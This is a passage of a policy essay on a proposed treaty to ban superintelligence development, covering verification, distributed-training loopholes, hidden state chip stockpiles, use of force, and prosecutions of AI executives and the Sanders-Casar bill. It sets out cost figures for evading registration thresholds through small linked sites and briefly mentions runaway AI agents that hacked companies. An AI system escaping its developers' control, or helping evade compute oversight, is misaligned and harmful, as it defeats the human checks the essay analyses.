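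| Amendments | Every member country must accept | The council decides alone |
| Verification | An international agency leads | The United States and China rely largely on their own intelligence services |

A council of only the United States and China would consist of the countries with the most capable AI, and it could respond quickly to new technology. But each country could veto inspections on its own territory, which neither could do alone in the 15-seat council. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both would still have satellites and spies. The arrangement is worse for other countries, which would give up control of their large clusters under rules they have no vote on.

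Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to the agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would confidentially disclose their most consequential systems each year, give notice of large training runs, and test verification methods. Binding limits would come only after that. By contrast, the website treaty's drafters advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of hand.

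### Training spread across small sites

In 2026 MIRI found a serious gap in its own proposal. Rahman, one of its researchers, modeled a developer who splits a training run among sites too small to require registration and connects them over ordinary home internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then the sites exchange compressed updates and average them. This wastes computing power but needs thousands of times less bandwidth than a datacenter uses.

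Rahman found that two sites with 16 H100s each, costing $1.6 million in total, could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. At the largest scale, a normal datacenter could train an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation.

The proposal already banned connecting the sites for a joint training run, but inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extends registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. But 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the $1.6 million network would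 still escape registration. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the agreement gives only the old limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Chip rules alone therefore won't stop a well-funded group from slightly exceeding 10^24 FLOP. That would matter a great deal if better algorithms made models of that size dangerous, but little otherwise. A frontier-scale network would be much harder to hide. MIRI expects it to need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it. This argument is persuasive for a private company but less so for a government that can imprison its technicians.

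### Secret state projects

Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters, with 16 to 100 H100s, would take until the second year, despite the treaty's 120-day deadline. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP before anyone found it, since that would take 117 days, but reaching 10^26 would take 32 years.

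Chips that a state hides are a greater danger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Together, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. A site that large would be conspicuous unless the state disguised it as another heavy user of electricity, so they suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter. But they would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence datacenters, where a secret project would be most likely.

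The Soviet biological weapons program, Biopreparat, operated behind civilian institutes, and Western governments understood its scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, about fifteen years after it began. An AI program would probably be harder to hide, because datacenters are easier to see than laboratories and the treaty would give inspectors the right to visit them. Pasechnik's defection also supports the treaty's promise of asylum for whistleblowers and their families, although fifteen years would be much too long to wait for someone to come forward.

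Biopreparat also illustrates the objection that a flawed treaty rewards cheats, who continue working after honest governments stop. MIRI acknowledges this danger when discussing countries that refuse to join, and proposes denying them chips. It argues that their existing chips would wear out, and that a country with little computing power would need many years of research to catch up.

This answer works well for most countries but less well for the United States and China, which have large stocks of chips and, in China's case, a growing chip industry. Either could openly break the treaty, expel the inspectors and resume frontier training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues write that dismantling the world's AI chips and their supply chain might delay such a restart by a decade or more. They chose instead to keep the chips, so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on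 monitoring and the threat of force.

### Surveillance and political power

The website's draft would let officials interview AI researchers and monitor their employment and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues removed "whereabouts" but kept the rest. The ban on publishing would face legal challenges in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

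Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This fits awkwardly with their main argument, since they think present methods are unlikely to produce an aligned superintelligence, but it should be more persuasive to readers who are optimistic about alignment. They also reply that governments can limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. That is plausible for inspecting a few hundred datacenters, but much less so if algorithms improved until officials had to monitor home computers. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty, but it also prevents the need for this more intrusive monitoring.

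### Escalation between nuclear powers

Scher and colleagues justify pre-emptive force by citing Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." A training run is not an armed attack, and the Charter overrides other treaties. Members of the draft treaty could still promise not to retaliate against one another, as its Article XII requires, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

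Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese project, it would have to risk war or accept the danger, much as it would without a treaty. The evidence might also be wrong, as American intelligence was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

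MIRI's researchers reply that deterrence works better when everyone knows in advance what will provoke an attack. Yudkowsky used the same argument to defend the airstrike sentence in his Time article. The researchers add that inspections and dispute procedures give frightened governments something to try before using force. Abecassis, one of the report's coauthors, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing an urgent common threat. The treaty would probably reduce the risk of a strike based on a misunderstanding. It would do less about a deliberate violation by a nuclear power, and such a coalition lasts only while its members agree that the threat is real.

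### Would the plan still be enough?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today," and they repeated this judgment in a 2026 conference paper. The judgment depended on what AI models could do at the time. In their notes on verification, they wrote that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people used it, as well as how companies trained new ones.

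By December 2026, AI models were writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and main stage of training, as soon as 2027. Existing models could plausibly find better algorithms that would make the training limits inadequate, so the judgment of November 2025 is no longer safe to rely on. This does not prove that those models could reach superintelligence while companies obeyed the limits.

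A treaty signed now would need rules for inference. The research ban presumably applies when an AI does the banned research, but inspectors would have to detect that work among millions of legitimate uses. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Governments could restrict the strongest unpublished models to approved uses, since companies run them in large datacenters that inspectors can find. They could not do this for a model that runs on fewer than 16 chips and whose weights are already public.

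In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, the spread of chips or continued algorithmic progress could make restraint effectively impossible, and that governments may not know when they have passed that point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks society already couldn't stop superintelligence if it wanted to and should acquire the ability to do so, a position that doesn't require support for a ban. Barnett likewise recommends steps that cost relatively little today, which MIRI lists as tracking chips, developing verification technology and sharing information between the United States and China. These steps would take time to put in place, and an emergency treaty could not work without them.

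## How a ban differs from prosecuting the leaders of AI companies

A treaty binds governments, so its limits would apply to the head of an AI company only through the laws each member country passed to carry it out. Some campaigners expect a more direct route, in which prosecutors charge the people who run AI companies with endangering everyone else.

A ban sets a rule for future conduct that applies to everyone under the legislators' authority, and anyone can avoid punishment by staying below the limit. A prosecution concerns what a particular person has already done. Prosecutors must prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, every element of an offense that already existed when the person acted. Enforcing a ban requires prosecutions, but prosecutors can bring a case without a ban if an older law already covers the conduct. In the United States, the most obvious candidate is the law against reckless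 endangerment.

### Reckless endangerment

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have borrowed from, makes it a misdemeanor to act recklessly in a way that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury," even if nobody is hurt. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and their conduct departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. New York's law is narrower, because the conduct must actually create a substantial risk of serious injury. Its felony version requires a grave risk of death and "depraved indifference to human life," and carries up to seven years in prison.

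Nobody has charged Dario Amodei with this, but he is the natural test case because he has published an estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. His awareness of the risk would be the easiest element to prove. His lawyers could still argue that the estimate covers the whole industry's actions over many years, and that no single training run at Anthropic carries nearly that much risk.

Whether the remaining risk is substantial depends on whether one counts expected deaths or the risk to each person. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,300, which sounds like a terrible harm to impose on the world. But each person's own risk would be one in a million, far below the roughly one-in-9,000 chance that an American dies on the road in a given year. Ordinary endangerment cases involve a handful of people near a gun or a car,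 so they give a court little help in choosing between these two ways of counting.

The risk must also be unjustifiable. A chief executive would point to the medical benefits of AI and argue that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. The pause campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk*, calls the second argument the "Anthropic Defense" and compares it to the plea of following orders. The argument is somewhat better than a drunk driver's excuse that other drivers were drunk too, because a cautious company at the frontier might reduce the total danger, and a jury could take that into account. Jurors would also have to find a gross departure from normal conduct, which could be difficult when their own government buys the industry's products.

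The hardest part of a prosecution would be proving a danger that has never materialized. Everyone knows how a bullet fired into a crowd kills people, and the Model Penal Code presumes danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person holding it believed it was unloaded. In an AI case, jurors would hear eminent scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. A prosecutor might do better to compare AI development to careless work on a bridge, but engineers have agreed standards for bridges and none for containing a superintelligence. OpenAI's runaway agents of 2026 would help show that a developer can lose control of its systems, but they hacked companies and did not put lives in obvious danger.

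California law is also an obstacle to prosecution. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the state has no general offense of reckless endangerment. Without a death to support a manslaughter charge, a prosecutor there would probably have to fall back on public nuisance.

Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of this more conventional kind into OpenAI. It concerns ChatGPT's alleged help in planning a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Investigators have victims, a weapon and a record of what the chatbot wrote. A conviction would give AI companies a strong reason to improve their filters but little reason to stop training larger models.

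### Trials after a disaster

Elmore expects a different kind of prosecution. She imagines "the Berkeley trials" following a disaster large enough to turn the public against AI development but small enough to survive. She thinks AI companies have been creating evidence against themselves by describing the danger while continuing development, asking for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and weakening their safety commitments. If the defendants argued that building a superintelligence broke no law, she would answer that defendants at Nuremberg said much the same.

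The precedent is weaker than she suggests. The Allies defined crimes against humanity after the fact, but murder was already a crime in every country concerned. Training a large AI model is legal, and the American Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. An international court would be less restricted, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows trials for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law. Prosecutors would have to show that such a principle covered AI development. If people had died, ordinary manslaughter charges would be simpler.

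Fear of a later trial might restrain some executives now, but only to the extent that they expect a disaster that courts would survive, since nobody will prosecute anyone after human extinction. An executive who thinks the likely outcomes are success or the end of the world has no reason to fear a tribunal. One of Elmore's readers suggested not prosecuting leaders who stop in time, except for any ordinary crimes, and demanding an international tribunal for those who continue until a catastrophe, which would at least reward stopping early.

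### Why removing one person changes little

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argued against violence, but his main argument also applies to a single prosecution.

Yudkowsky writes that Google would replace Demis Hassabis if he tried to close Google DeepMind. If Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. Ruining one company would free its chips for the others, because Nvidia already sells everything it can make. Any researcher could be replaced too, because someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns against coal, where blocking one power station leaves the world slightly cooler. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5% of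 the victims. The delay would be less than 5%, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of researchers.

Yudkowsky concludes that only a rule that applies everywhere can work. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave it to them and the company. Cities or countries can make different rules about products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he considers it a matter for treaties.

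The argument is convincing when the person removed is chosen at random, and Yudkowsky does write of a government "randomly" ruining one company, but a conviction is less random. If an American court jailed one chief executive for training a frontier model, the others would know that they might be next, and so would their boards, lenders and insurers. The jailed executive's company would also struggle to recruit a replacement. A few convictions could therefore prevent much of the development that a national ban would prevent.

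A ban created through prosecutions would be patchy and unclear, however. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts. An appeals court could set a precedent, but only for its own state, and companies might move to another. Nobody would know how large a training run could be without risking prosecution. Most importantly, an American conviction would have no force in China, so companies there could continue their work.

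### Lawful force and individual violence

Some opponents argue that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would have to approve of attacking the people who build it, and they treat this as a reason to reject the belief. Yudkowsky replies that a danger can be real even if someone might use it to justify violence. He also denies that the belief requires approving of attacks, since an attack would not prevent the disaster. Similarly, a parent who is 99.9% sure that a child has terminal cancer has no reason to kill puppies, because killing them would not cure the cancer.

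One commenter found the comparison unfair to the attacker's way of thinking, because Altman does influence AI development, whereas puppies have nothing to do with cancer. Another suggested that the attacker may have wanted to frighten other executives or demonstrate commitment. The argument that executives are replaceable doesn't address those motives, but Yudkowsky also argues that movements that use violence lose public sympathy and usually fail. Commenters disputed the evidence for this, partly because successful movements tend to hide their violent episodes. One who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire.

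Both of Yudkowsky's arguments are practical. He chose them because he expected appeals to his allies' good morals to leave some readers unconvinced. But practical arguments weaken if the facts behind them are wrong, whereas a plain rule against murder would hold even if an industry did depend on one irreplaceable person.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his proposal relies on force, but he argues that people can predict and avoid lawful force because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn. Even an unjust law can have this advantage over banditry. He wants Altman to fear only what everyone else fears from their country, state, county and city, with one rule added for everyone against building superintelligence. He writes that Altman should otherwise have no fear of violence, "nor fire in the night."

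The first commenter in the essay's discussion accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament used legitimate force against Charles I because it upheld norms that the king was violating, and that states can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The example of Parliament does not justify a lone arsonist, who answers to nobody and follows no rule that anyone else can learn. But the point about prosecutors counts against using reckless endangerment in this way. A district attorney who charged one executive for work that the whole industry had done openly for years would be using state force that the defendant could hardly have predicted.

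The draft treaty has a milder form of the same problem. Any member could use force based on its own interpretation of "credible evidence," so a government that stayed near the limits would have to guess how the most nervous member might react.

### Penalties under the draft treaty

The treaty would create crimes as well as impose duties on states. Under Article IX of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each country would have a domestic agency penalize people and organizations that carry out restricted research. The penalties must deter and be "proportionate to the severity of the violation." The draft sets no prison terms, so the same experiment might bring a fine in one country and a long sentence in another. The agency would also have to keep researchers informed about what is off limits and run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by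 accident. Researchers would therefore have fair warning, which they would lack if prosecuted under a vague older law.

Article IX refers to "domestic" researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, requiring each member to punish its own citizens for prohibited work anywhere in the world. Without a similar clause, an AI researcher could move to a country outside the treaty and continue the work, subject only to any laws their home country chose to apply abroad.

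A note to the draft suggests a heavier sanction, in which members might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth." This would require a new offense, because the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, defines a crime against humanity as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The court also normally requires that defendants meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Someone who expects a superintelligence to cure cancer, and puts the chance of disaster at 10%, neither intends a disaster nor knows that one will follow. In addition, the United States and China have not joined the court.

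The word "deliberately" would also require prosecutors to prove intent. Article II assumes that an unauthorized run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That assumption may suit dealings between governments, but prosecutors could not rely on it in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that judges may not instruct jurors to presume a defendant's intent. Prosecutors would do better to charge the defendant with exceeding the limit, which inspectors can measure.

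### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026 would impose a criminal ban in one country. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would permanently outlaw any system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

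In their summary, Sanders and Casar list prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compare these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the 20-year terms would apply in some cases and that several current employees of AI companies support the bill.

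The bill's widest provision lists six warning signs, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that examines the wording. The traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. Reason therefore concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models, which is correct if the sponsors' description of those models is accurate.

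The criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations. Prosecutors would avoid the main difficulty of an ordinary endangerment case, because they would presumably have to show only that the defendant ignored a substantial risk that a model had a forbidden trait. They could leave it to Congress to judge whether such models risk human extinction. But the traits are much vaguer than a limit on computation. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

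Compared with the draft treaty, the bill is looser on training and stricter on models that already exist. Its pause begins at 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit, so a company could legally train a model with several times the computation the treaty allows, provided that the model showed none of the six traits. The treaty would let people keep using today's models under supervision, while the bill could make possessing them a crime. Punishing a company for keeping such a model after the law took effect would not be retroactive, because the company could have deleted it.

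The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Yudkowsky would also object to a ban being unilateral, though his remedy is to include other countries. The bill makes international agreements an aim of American policy, but its criminal penalties would not depend on them. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, which he thought might win some Republican votes. A narrower offense would be easier to explain to a jury, but it still has to be drafted, since the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

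### Four cases

The table applies current American law and the draft treaty to four situations, assuming member countries have written the treaty's limits into their criminal law.

| Case | Prosecution under current law | Treaty ban |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive trains a frontier model today | Possible in theory in some states, but very hard to prove without a victim | No offense, because the rule does not yet exist |
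| The same person exceeds 10^24 FLOP after the treaty takes effect | As hard as before | A national court can convict on evidence of the run's size and the defendant's knowledge |
| A researcher publishes a banned training method | Almost certainly no offense | National penalties under Article IX, with a likely free-speech challenge in the United States |
| A government outside the treaty trains a frontier model | No realistic prospect of a trial | Denial of chips, then sanctions, and force as a last resort |

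Under the treaty, a case against a chief executive would depend on a measurement of computing power rather than an argument about the probability of extinction. A researcher who publishes a more efficient way to train a model would be worse off under the ban than under any plausible prosecution, because the paper endangers nobody directly. The ban covers such papers only because many of them together would make the limits on computing power useless.

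The last case has no defendant. The government would have received warnings and could shut the datacenter down, so force against it would meet Yudkowsky's standard of being predictable and avoidable. That standard is not met for a night-shift technician, who may not know about the warnings, has broken none of his country's laws, and could die in an airstrike without having had a choice about the project. Under the draft treaty, members are to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical." A warning to evacuate would protect the technician better, but it would also give the government time to move its chips.
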